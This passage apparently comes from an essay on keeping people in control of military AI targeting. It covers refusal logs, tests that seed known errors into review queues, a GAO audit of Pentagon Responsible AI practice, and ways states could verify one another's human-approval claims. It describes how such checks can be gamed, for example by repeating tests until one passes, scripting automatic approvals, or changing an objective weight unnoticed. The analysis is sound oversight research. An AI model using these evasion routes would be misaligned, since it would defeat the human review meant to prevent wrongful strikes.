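Recording refusals takes little time. If fifteen seconds per entry is realistic, a reviewer who decides 96 cases in a day spends at most 24 minutes on the log. The log could show that staff had sent a refused target to a second reviewer known to approve everything, which a list of approvals would not. Somebody outside the chain of command should keep the log, because a reviewer may refuse less often if the commander can use it to find out who is slowing things down.

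The safe way to stop depends on the weapon. A drone can fly home, but a missile already in flight may have to dive into the sea, and a ship's crew could be killed if its gun stopped when a radio failed. Requiring weapons to stop when they lose contact also rewards jamming, because the opponent can prevent an attack by cutting the link. The commander could make jamming less effective by allowing a weapon to finish an approved attack on a fixed target, such as a radar station, but not to choose another target.

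### Slipping errors into the queue

Logs can show that reviewers had time to look, but not that they would have noticed a mistake. A force can test this by putting nominations it knows to be wrong into the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the reviewers miss a share *p* of these errors, and that each one is an independent trial. The chance that they catch all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a team that misses 5 percent, with 59 errors, this is

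0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the reviewers catch all 59 of 59 errors, one can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such errors, because a team that misses 5 percent or more would get a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. With 58 errors, that chance could be as high as 5.1 percent, slightly too high for 95 percent confidence.

A test that allows one miss needs more errors, because the team can now pass in two ways. With 93 errors, the chance that a team that misses 5 percent will catch them all or miss exactly one is

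0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.0085 + 0.0415 = 0.05

The exact figure is slightly below 5 percent. The longer test is fairer to good reviewers. A team that misses only 1 percent of errors would pass the 59-error test 55 percent of the time and the 93-error test 76 percent of the time. A team that catches only 60 percent of errors would miss about 24 of 59, so it would fail either test.

A force could cheat by repeating the test until it passes. A team that misses 5 percent of errors has a 39 percent chance of getting at least one perfect score in ten attempts at the shorter test, so the force should report every attempt. Reviewers could also catch all 59 errors by rejecting everything, so the testers need to count the correct nominations that reviewers reject and set a limit for that too.

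The errors should be rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of rare errors. If 2 percent of nominations are wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 2,950 nominations. Ten reviewers, each checking 12 an hour, would finish in just over three eight-hour days. Each would see only about six errors, so the result would apply to the team as a whole, and one careless reviewer could go unnoticed. Testing each reviewer on all 2,950 would take about a month at that pace.

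The biggest limitation is that exercise errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may look harder, and testers can insert only mistakes they have thought of. Catching 59 buses labelled as launchers is almost no evidence that reviewers would catch a school listed as a barracks. To test for an error like the one in Minab, testers would have to falsify the database that all the reviewers use and leave the truth only in a recent satellite image. They could also copy errors from past operations, but only those that somebody discovered. Inserting false targets during a real operation would avoid the unusual alertness, but a missile could hit one if the safeguards failed.

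The test works much less well for goals. Suppose a commander chooses a plan twice a day, and testers want to know whether the commander would notice that all three plans on the screen violate a neighbour's airspace. Showing the commander 59 such lists would take about a month, even if every list were a test. Testers could instead secretly change the weight the system gives to civilian deaths before one exercise and see whether anyone notices. One trial wouldn't produce a reliable error rate, but if nobody noticed, the staff would learn that the objective could change without their noticing.

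### What American auditors found

Somebody has to design these tests and read the logs. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how well the Pentagon was applying its own Responsible AI guidelines. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one selected project. The projects' tasks included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

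The guidelines are six tenets from a 2021 memo. They mainly stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Officials on most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them, but officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in four projects matched the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

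Ten selected projects out of 378 can't show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers came from officials involved in the work, who had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The uncertainty about monitoring is especially worrying, because a commander won't know to reconsider an approval if nobody is watching for changes in the system's behaviour.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Officials understood that the tenets were important, but ignoring them didn't necessarily break a rule.

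The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for its Responsible AI Division, which was responsible for promoting the guidelines, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. A council for sharing solutions didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter. During that gap, four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration could have helped with.

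Three people couldn't examine 378 uses of AI in any depth, but each part of the department was supposed to appoint its own Responsible AI lead to share the work. A more lasting problem is that the division's job, as officials described it to GAO, includes speeding up the adoption of AI as well as testing and monitoring it. As the auditors argue, responsible practice can speed adoption because troops will more readily use a system they trust. But when a test delays a system that Hegseth wants quickly, the division has a reason to end the test early.

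Hegseth's January strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible" to include using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, but it had done neither by 22 October. GAO had also recommended a timeline for fully identifying the department's AI workforce, and listed that recommendation as still open.

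### Checking another state's promise

American auditors can question American officials, but a rival government can't, and the usual methods of arms control wouldn't help it much. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, and inspectors under nuclear treaties have counted warheads. But a single software setting may decide whether a drone waits for approval, so a state could show inspectors the version that waits and load the other onto a thousand drones the next day.

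Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few armed forces would agree, because an opponent who knew how it recognised launchers could learn to fool it. Even with full access, inspectors would see only the software installed that day.

Logs could help without revealing so much. Each day, a state could give a neutral body a cryptographic digest of its strike records, which by itself would reveal nothing about the strikes. After a disputed attack, the state would hand over the records for that attack, and the body would check that they matched the digest. The digest could be built so that the body could do this without seeing any other records. The state would find it very hard to change its records after submitting the digest, but it could still create false ones in the first place, for example with a script that clicked "approve" every five minutes.

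Numbers of people and attacks are harder to fake. If a force carried out 600 attacks in an hour and inspectors knew it had only 20 review stations, each attack could have had, on average, at most two minutes of one reviewer's time. That would disprove a claim that reviewers had spent ten minutes on each attack, though it wouldn't prove that they had spent even two. Outside observers could sometimes make the same calculation from satellite images and intelligence about the force's size. The calculation would fail if commanders had approved a list of fixed targets days earlier.

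Inspectors can also confirm that a weapon lacks a part more easily than they can confirm that nobody uses the part. States could agree to use only attack drones that lack an onboard computer powerful enough to recognise targets, or that a pilot steers through a cable. Such an agreement would be easier to verify than a promise about human approval, but a state that expected jamming would lose much of the benefit of buying autonomous drones. A factory could also add the missing computer later, because ordinary electronics are small and cheap.

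An inquiry after an incident could reveal more about a single strike. In DiNapoli's simplified example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If many men there wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the commander or the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never distinguish the colours and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the original order, the sensor images, the test results and the training records. For an AI planner, they would also need the model version and the weights in use that day.

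Allies sometimes cooperate in such inquiries, as they did after the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. An enemy is much less likely to share its records, and a government may withhold its findings even from its own public. An inquiry also can't begin unless somebody knows that a strike went wrong.

This makes restraint harder for states in the delegation game. They can detect some delegation in large-scale attacks, when there are too many for people to have had time to review. Delegation of aims is even harder for a rival to detect, because a minister who adopted a program's objective without thinking would look the same from outside as one who had spent a week choosing it.
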